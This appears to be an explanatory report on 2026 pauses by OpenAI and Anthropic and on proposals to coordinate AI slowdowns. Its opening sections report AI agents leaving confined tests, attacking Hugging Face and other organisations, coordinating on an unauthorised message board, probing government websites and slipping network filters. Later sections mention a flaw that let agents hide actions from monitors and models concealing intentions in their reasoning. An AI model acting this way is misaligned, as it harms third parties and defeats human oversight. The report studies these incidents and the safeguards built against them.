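The test measured how well OpenAI's agents could turn software flaws into working attacks. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, the agents left their confined test environment on their own initiative and attacked Hugging Face over the internet. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how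 the test's scoring worked.

In late July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Axios reported that someone had accidentally given the models internet access, so they did not technically escape. Meta gave a similar explanation for its own incident. Google's model got into three companies' systems during a hacking test.

A misconfigured test is easier to fix than a model that can escape a sealed one. But these models could have ignored the unexpected internet connection, and instead they used it to attack strangers' computers.

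OpenAI then reviewed its agents' activity and found more cases. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. Most of the cases it has described were less serious than the July attack. For example, some agents collected freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without instructions to do so. The evaluation organisation Transluce said that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, 2026). OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department said it found no evidence that its website or databases were affected.

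### What each company stopped

Both companies kept developing AI during their pauses. The table shows which parts they stopped.

| Company and date | What stopped | What continued | Length | Stated use of the time | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Some research, under new security controls | Two weeks | Securing research environments, extending monitoring | None announced |
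| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Start date not given | Checking the model's behaviour and the safeguards | METR and Redwood Research reported on the attack, not the restart |
| Anthropic, summer | External hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning environments | Other training | Several weeks | Improving alignment and security | None known |
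| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models with tools | Work without tools | 11 days | Attacking its own defences and repairing them | None announced |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model; new frontier releases | Other research and development | At least six weeks for pretraining | Protecting model weights, improving alignment | Embedded evaluators, who have published nothing on the delay |

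The public usually learned about pauses late. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended, and did not give exact dates. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although it later described the pause as following the Hugging Face incident.

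Anthropic's summer halts are harder to interpret. In mid-August it said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Both statements can be true, since a company can suspend some training environments and keep training the model in others. But someone who read only the first statement would have thought Anthropic was carrying on as usual.

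News reports also disagreed about why OpenAI paused in September. The Los Angeles Times linked the pause to the government websites, because OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing those cases. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) noted that OpenAI had attributed the pause in its own report to a separate escape on 20 September. The dates support OpenAI's account. The company later said it had resumed on 1 October after 11 days, so the pause must have begun on 20 September, five days before the announcement.

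### Did OpenAI fix the problem in August?

Right after the July attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. It moved safety and alignment research to the new, more secure environments first, so the slowdown favoured that work at least a little.

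OpenAI admitted that its monitors had not covered every training run in which a model could use tools. It extended them to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The new system was meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

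OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and 23 days later a research model reached the internet from a training environment that should have had no access to it. The model found a gap in the network filtering and sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot. One was "What is the capital of France", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*.

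OpenAI's internal monitoring system raised an alert, and a staff member acknowledged it within three minutes. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it did not, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand. If the alert belonged to the most serious category, as an escape onto the internet presumably does, OpenAI took at least four times as long as its own rule allowed.

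*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) concluded that the upgrades OpenAI made after the July attack were not enough. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, had welcomed the August pause and argued that pacing means taking as long as you need to meet a reasonable standard of safety. By that definition, OpenAI resumed training too early.

On the other hand, asking a chatbot for the capital of France is much less harmful than breaking into a company. OpenAI's new safeguards might be part of the reason for the difference, but the comparison is weak because the model and the task were both different.

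### What OpenAI did with eleven days in September

After the September escape, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, said the big question was whether OpenAI would "slap a Band-Aid on this" and quickly resume training or fix the root cause.

Besides closing the gap, OpenAI abandoned the model that had escaped and barred its frontier models from the internet during training. It also set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. These flaws and mistakes let the agents leave their test environments, move between systems and reach the live internet.

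OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is only partly reassuring, because a more capable agent might find a more difficult route.

This is the best evidence that any of the 2026 pauses reduced a danger. OpenAI looked for holes in its defences, found several and repaired them. It could have done this without stopping its training, but then its most capable models would have kept using tools in research environments that still had those holes.

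Other people benefited too. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but did not release a new version until OpenAI told them about the flaw (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

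The successful escapes also suggest that OpenAI missed many weaknesses during the August pause. It said at the time that it was hardening its research environments and testing them against attack, yet its agents could still get out a few weeks later. A company that pauses until it has fixed every weakness it knows about may still resume with many it hasn't found.

Outsiders also can't be confident that the repairs were complete. On 22 October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems that they had carried out earlier in the year. They had found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

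Another limit of monitoring is that a model can learn to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning if it detects that it is being monitored, as OpenAI's own research found in 2025. A pause gives engineers time to install more monitors, but these may miss a model that has learned to do this.

OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again after the September pause, as AI develops and other problems appear.

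### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's pretraining delay was different because no accident prompted it. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, but he thinks companies need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. Anthropic decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it had in November, so it moved the start of pretraining to January. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by then, though it will judge that progress itself.

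Anthropic is also changing what its staff work on. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. If they stay in their new jobs after January, the moves could matter more than the six-week delay. They also partly answer the common objection that developers will carry on with the same work during a pause and merely publish the results later.

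A delay before pretraining is especially useful for other changes. Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models to make their weights harder to steal, and it is much better to finish this before the new weights exist. It is also improving its pretraining data, which would be hard to do halfway through a run.

Anthropic says it has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number doesn't show how many were serious. Amodei says it is typical of what AI is finding across the industry.

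Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" compared with the few months that usually separate American companies. If Anthropic lost six weeks, a three-month lead over a rival would shrink by nearly half, and a lead of six to twelve months over a Chinese developer would shrink by an eighth to a quarter.

Postponing pretraining by six weeks may set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because it can keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning while its researchers look for better training methods. A run that starts in January can use whatever they discover in December, so the resulting model might be more capable than one begun in November. Lifland took this continued work into account when he estimated that the voluntary steps of 2026 would delay dangerous capabilities by only days or weeks.

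A general acceleration in AI development can also offset the delay. Anthropic had recently let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. According to the Associated Press, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping. At that rate, a company could stop all work for six weeks of the year and still make about 77% more progress than in the year before.

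#### A delay or a gap in the schedule?

Some readers wondered whether Anthropic had given up anything. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the company might have finished pretraining some models. In that case, it would need its chips for the next stage of training anyway and could call an ordinary gap in its schedule a pause.

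Another commenter replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that, if it were false, someone inside the company would probably expose it. This is reasonable, especially as many of Anthropic's employees care a great deal about safety. But an employee would have something to expose only if the claim were clearly false. If Anthropic planned to start in late November and then found several good reasons to wait, even its staff might disagree about how much of the delay was for safety.

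The embedded evaluators could help by checking the original schedule and how the chips were used during the delay, but they may not see enough. Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that companies are doing good things by letting evaluators in, though they are not giving them the full employee-like access they promised because they have trade secrets to protect. A training schedule is the sort of information a company would want to keep from its rivals.

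### The 14-day wait

Anthropic waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help improve later ones. This will slow progress only slightly, because researchers can still use the previous model in the meantime. If the new model would make them 20% faster, they would lose a little under three days of work over the two weeks. They would lose more if each model were a much bigger improvement on the last, which is also when recursive self-improvement would be most worrying.

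The wait is probably more valuable as a chance to inspect the model. If a new model deceives its users or sabotages its work, Anthropic has two weeks to notice before the model writes code for its successor. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the rule as covering only capabilities research, so safety researchers could start using the best model two weeks before their colleagues.

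A two-week wait may still be too short, because testers sometimes need longer to investigate a complicated model, as Anthropic found with its laboratory trial on biological weapons. Amodei himself calls the wait experimental and recommends a much longer one.

### What did pausing cost?

OpenAI said in August that its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its essay *People must remain in control of the future*, as described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, said that the September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI added that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

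None of these statements includes a figure, and OpenAI has an interest in making its sacrifice sound large. The eleven-day pause explains only a small part of the company's difficulties that autumn. It had no new flagship until 17 November mostly because it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and it would have had to fix that model's behaviour even if training had never stopped.

OpenAI was also short of computing power. In September it stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan so that existing subscribers would have enough capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company with more customers than its chips can serve can earn money by using training chips to serve them instead. OpenAI has not said that it did this, and a research cluster may be hard to adapt at short notice. But the shortage makes it harder to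 tell how much the pause cost the company, or how far safety alone explains its interest in slowing down.

A pause can also benefit the company. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left OpenAI without the August pause. Several had left recently, including its head of safety systems and two others who had led safety or alignment work. Replacing experienced researchers is slow and expensive, so if the two-week pause kept a few of them, it might have saved OpenAI at least as much as it cost.

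Anthropic's investors did not seem to mind its delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have moved them, and one day's price is weak evidence of how shareholders would treat a longer delay. Anthropic could also afford to wait, having just raised $81 billion from its share sale. A six-week delay would do more harm to a smaller company that needed a new model to attract its next investors.

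### Did rivals get ahead?

Google, which seemed the company most likely to benefit from the pauses, competed strongly but did not take the lead. It launched four Gemini 4 models between 30 September and 18 November, starting while OpenAI's training was still on hold. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same weeks. The last of Google's four models, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked third at launch on an index of overall ability compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

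Google's launches were not a response to the pauses. It announced the first model, Argon, ten days after OpenAI stopped training, when its staff had already been using Argon for several weeks. All four launches came before Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November.

OpenAI and Anthropic could keep launching models during or soon after their pauses because they had done much of the work earlier. A delay to pretraining in November affects what a company can sell months later, so the autumn's rankings cannot show how much Anthropic's delay will set it back. Its rivals' decisions about their own training in December and January will be more informative, if outsiders learn of them.

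Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by about as much as Anthropic's planned delay. OpenAI's two complete pauses add up to 25 days, and it held back its largest run for longer. If both leaders lost about the same amount of time, neither gave the other much of an advantage. The same commenter suspected that the two companies felt able to slow down because Chinese developers were finding it harder to copy their models and had started to fall behind. Neither company has confirmed this explanation. If it is right, they might be less willing to slow down when a rival is catching up.

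Nobody can know what would have happened in 2026 if these companies had not paused. The number of incidents is a poor measure of what the pauses achieved, since a company that monitors its agents more closely will find more bad behaviour even if its agents are improving. Most of the available evidence also comes from the companies themselves, including the length of the September pause and the flaws OpenAI found during it.

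Speed is easier to measure. METR has already used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company was developing its models before the delay, and it could repeat the estimate in the spring. If Anthropic were still developing models at least twice as fast as the year before, the six-week delay would have given time for better security but done very little to slow the race.

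## Can AI companies agree to slow down together?

Anthropic chose its six-week delay alone, which gave its rivals time to catch up. An agreement could remove that disadvantage. If the companies are in an assurance game, each will go slow once it can trust the others to do the same, so the agreement has to create that trust.

An agreement among companies not to build models above a certain level of ability until they can monitor them reliably would need five things: a measure of ability that works on every company's models, a limit based on that measure, a way to verify that nobody has secretly passed the limit, a penalty for anyone who does, and a way to deal with developers that never signed. Companies and their employees have proposed parts of such an agreement since 2018, but nobody has put all five together.

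### Proposals from 2018 to 2026

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It said it would stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did. The charter said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Keeping this promise would prevent a reckless race in the final stage of development. But OpenAI decides which rivals are safety-conscious and how close they are to success, and a company that has spent billions of dollars trying to win has an incentive to decide that no rival qualifies.

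OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year, with the backing of an international authority that could inspect them. OpenAI did not explain how anyone would measure that rate.

Two months later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, but its members have not used it to limit what they build. Rivals can still cooperate quite closely without such limits. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's public models, having relaxed some external safeguards so the tests would work, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic found some "concerning behavior" in two OpenAI models, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's models did less well against jailbreaks. The tests did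 not include GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, but an agreement to slow down would require companies to know about each other's unreleased models.

The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support work on the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for a slowdown. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes their disagreement about what should come next. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to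 design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in.

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that some critics asked why AI companies needed the US government to stop work the companies could stop themselves. The signatories answered that any company that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thinks some steps could happen out of order.

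Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the plan within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But endorsing a direction commits a company to very little. Even Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised controls to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. President Trump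 called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino notes that it creates no new legal requirements. None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company can train its models.

### Could perplexity be the common measure?

On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed shared limits based partly on *perplexity*, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

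A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. To calculate perplexity, a tester takes the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms over all *N* tokens in the text. The perplexity is the exponential of that average:

perplexity = exp( −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N* )

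If the model gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 every time, the average is ln 4 and the perplexity is 4, which matches the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely options. If the probability is always 1/2 instead, the perplexity is 2. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Pachocki published the average itself, called the log-perplexity, for OpenAI's models. (The middle column assumes natural logarithms, which are usual.)

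| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What models could do at about this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Reason productively in steps |
| 0.76 (a recent model) | 2.1 | Solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" |

Pachocki wants companies to agree on a first limit and not pass it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He is particularly worried that AI will start to discover much better pretraining methods, perhaps as soon as 2027, and that work on monitoring will not keep up.

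Perplexity has some advantages for this purpose. A developer can measure it before giving a model any further training, and it remains useful after models have mastered the usual tests. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would not account for. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, gave this as a reason to prefer perplexity to a limit on computing power.

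But companies would have trouble comparing their scores, because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a 100-character passage, and the negative logarithms add up to 20 for each. If one splits the passage into 25 tokens, its log-perplexity is 20/25, or 0.8. If the other splits it into 20 tokens, its log-perplexity is 20/20, or 1.0. That gap is about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and some of OpenAI's recent models.

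Under an agreement, a company near the limit could use longer tokens to make its model look less capable. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests measuring bits per byte instead, which divides a model's total loss by the amount of text rather than the number of tokens. In this example, both models would get the same score.

The result also depends on the test text. OpenAI used a sample of its own internal code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Microsoft needed OpenAI's permission to test its MAI-2 Base model on the same sample. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the comparison was fair because both companies use the same tokens. If OpenAI published the sample, other companies' models might memorize it. A company could also score worse on code, and so stay within the limit, by leaving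 code out of pretraining and teaching it later.

Perplexity's most serious weakness is that it measures only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI made its models far more capable through reinforcement learning and by having them reason before they answer. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of these gains. Pachocki accepts that perplexity misses them and proposes using it with other measurements.

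It is also hard to know where to set the limit. Pachocki writes that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which score. If the companies chose 0.70 and dangerous abilities had already appeared at 0.72, the agreement would take effect too late. Google DeepMind researchers also say that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

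On 30 November, OpenAI endorsed the approach in a statement by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed that the criteria for passing the first threshold focus on whether people can still monitor the model. But Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not give a number for the threshold or say who would check compliance or punish a breach. Altman called it "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

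| Proposal | Common measure | Limit | Verification | Penalty | Developers outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | None, only a rough trigger | OpenAI stops competing | None | None | Binds only OpenAI |
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | None | None | None | None for building too fast | Covers members only |
| Employees' letter (2026) | Asks for tools | None | Asks for tools | None | Seeks an international effort |
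| Amodei's plan (2026) | Not chosen | Left to later talks | Embedded evaluators | None specified | Hopes to include China later |
| White House Accord (2026) | None | None | Outside auditors without a common method | None | Covers six American companies |
| OpenAI's proposal (2026) | Perplexity with other tests | Promised, without a number | Not specified | Not specified | Hopes every frontier company will join |

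Publishing the scores was still useful because it gave OpenAI's rivals information that companies usually keep secret. Altman thinks the White House signatories could discuss perplexity when they meet to set standards. Anthropic has not published comparable figures. Mowshowitz thinks securities law may explain this, since Anthropic is in a quiet period until 14 December after its share sale.

### What can embedded evaluators verify?

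Even a good measure is of little use if each company reports its own score. Embedded evaluators could check the scores because they work inside the company and can see how it trains its models, while an ordinary tester may see only a finished model.

Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessors have. Anthropic staff can talk to them much as they would to colleagues. The METR employees still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

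METR was then the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic was also arranging work with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was talking to Hugging Face.

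NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Under the final terms of Anthropic's agreement with METR, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

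Before the embedded programme, Anthropic arranged for METR to study how fast it was developing AI. The company redacted some of the findings in this November study that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including an analysis of what might slow progress, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

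McCandlish's second reason is good, since publishing ways to make faster progress would defeat the purpose of a slowdown. But a pacing agreement would depend on this kind of information. If evaluators published only whether a company had stayed within the limit, its rivals would have to trust the evaluators' judgment.

Whether evaluators deserve trust depends partly on who pays them. Anthropic's conditions call for evaluators that are financially independent of the company they assess. For instance, they should not own its shares or receive its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR has mostly relied on donations. A commercial evaluator such as Faculty needs a paying client, and if that client is the company under review, the evaluator has a reason to please it. The companies could pay into a common fund instead, but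 someone else would still need to choose the evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI now do themselves.

The team may also be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's documents. But over two years, six full-time people put in more than ten times as many hours as INPO's inspectors spend at a nuclear site, although an AI company also changes much faster than a reactor.

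Six people with the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors might also miss a training run that the assessors do not know about. To check compliance with a limit on the pace of development, they would need records of what every large group of chips was doing. Each of the other companies in the agreement would also need evaluators with the same access, or Anthropic would be proving its restraint to rivals without getting any proof of theirs.

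### Would an agreement be legal?

In the United States, a company that agreed with competitors to slow down could face an antitrust lawsuit. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification, and agreements to limit output are a classic example. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a court could treat a coordinated pause as illegal *per se*, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

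Felstead cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, in which the Supreme Court wrote that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se. The Court made an exception for football and applied the rule of reason, because teams can't compete without agreeing on some rules, but it still found the broadcasting limits illegal. AI companies would find it hard to claim the same exception, because each can sell its models without agreeing on anything with the others.

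Safety might not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since a catastrophe could harm millions of people who never bought their products. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves of the agreement.

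European law is more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that limit or control "technical development" among those it prohibits, though it allows exemptions. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaner diesel exhaust. AI companies would say their case is different because they would be slowing down to protect the public, while the carmakers held back a technology that would have done so. The case still shows that an agreement to slow down a technology can be illegal even if it does not fix prices.

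Many other kinds of safety cooperation are probably lawful. American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, which suggests that the Frontier Model Forum can exchange similar warnings about AI. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act makes courts judge joint research and standard-setting by the rule of reason, although it does not protect every restriction companies might add. Companies can also test each other's models or agree on a common format for safety reports, since each remains free to decide what to build and when. They can lobby together for a law that would slow them all down.

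The legal risk rises as a pause becomes more binding. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement for a court to condemn. If the companies sign a formal agreement, it may be illegal per se. In an intermediate version, each company signs its own contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This version is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

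AI companies need commitments, verification and penalties to be sure that their rivals will slow down, but a plaintiff could use these measures as proof of an illegal agreement.

This helps explain why Altman and Amodei disagree about how much help they need from the government. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Altman would welcome federal safety standards but says OpenAI can work on safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei says some kinds of coordination that would be effective for pacing are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Both have a point, because OpenAI can improve its monitoring, publish its perplexity scores or pause its own training tomorrow, but companies would be much safer legally if they had the government's permission before agreeing to a binding limit.

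David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow frontier AI development without waiting for the government. They could legally do so if each company acted independently. But each would then face the disadvantages of unilateral restraint, which an agreement is meant to remove.

The government has good reason to be careful about granting an antitrust exemption. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. The leading companies might set a limit just above their own models and present it as a safety measure, or use their meetings to discuss prices. A narrow exemption could cover only agreed tests and pauses, with public terms and an expiry date. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors,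 and Felstead also wants them to issue guidance on safety agreements.

### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement among American companies could slow AI only until someone else catches up. Amodei accepts this, and Berkowitz quotes his warning that if democratic countries slow down by more than their lead over China, unrestrained Chinese projects "will pull ahead". That lead is shorter than the extra time he wants for alignment work, so he needs a longer lead, an agreement with China, or both.

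His plan to extend the American lead through chip export controls and better protection against copying may make an agreement harder to reach. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that he is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an American proposal for joint restraint was meant to keep them behind.

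Amodei describes four possible levels of agreement with China, starting with the easiest:

1. Both sides ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. Both test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. Both limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.
4. Both substantially slow or pause AI development as a whole.

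He compares the third level to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles, and argues that each side would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". But a limit on AI would be harder to verify. Countries can count missiles by satellite, whereas The New Indian Express notes that, from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much like one answering customers' questions. A useful precedent is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. By the same logic, the first two levels are more realistic for now, although neither would slow the race much.

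Chinese developers might also refuse for commercial reasons. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a September discussion, participants asked whether Zhipu and Moonshot, two Chinese developers still producing new models, would slow down too. A company that is behind gains more from a leader's pause than from joining it. But followers that rely on distillation might also slow down if the leaders released nothing new.

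Open-weight developers are a problem in democratic countries too. France's Mistral releases open-weight models and has not signed the White House accord. Microsoft has not signed it either, and its published perplexity score suggests its pretraining is not far behind OpenAI's. If the signatories stopped at a limit and one outside developer published the weights of a model that exceeded that limit, every other developer could build on that model.

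Open-weight developers would be the easiest to check, though only after release, because anyone with the test text could then measure the base model's perplexity. A developer that keeps its best model internal would be much harder. The companies in an agreement might therefore want an exit clause that let them speed up again if an outsider came close to the limit. To use it fairly, they would have to know how capable the outsider's unreleased models were, and for a Chinese developer they would probably be relying on guesses or spies.

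## What can law add to company restraint?

An agreement among companies binds only those that sign it, and American antitrust law may forbid the kind that would work best. A law can cover every developer that sells in a market, including those that would never have volunteered. Lawmakers don't have to write all the detailed rules themselves, though. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described *enforced self-regulation*, which works in four steps:

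1. Each company writes safety rules that suit its own business.
2. A public agency approves the rules, or sends them back if they are too weak.
3. A compliance team inside the company checks that staff follow the rules. If managers overrule the team, its director must tell the agency.
4. The agency checks that the team is doing its job, and the state punishes a breach of the company's rules as a breach of the law.

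Having companies write their own rules for an agency to approve seems to suit AI, because companies know their own models best and can rewrite rules much faster than a legislature can. But a company could write rules full of loopholes, and the agency might lack the expertise to notice. Approving a separate rulebook for each company is also a lot of work, although there are few frontier AI companies.

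### How much of this do current laws do?

The frontier AI laws that have passed mostly require what the leading companies already did voluntarily. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found the same four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. Stricter proposals failed, including California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

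| Law | Who it covers | What a company must publish or have checked | Can it weaken its own rules? | Highest fine | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
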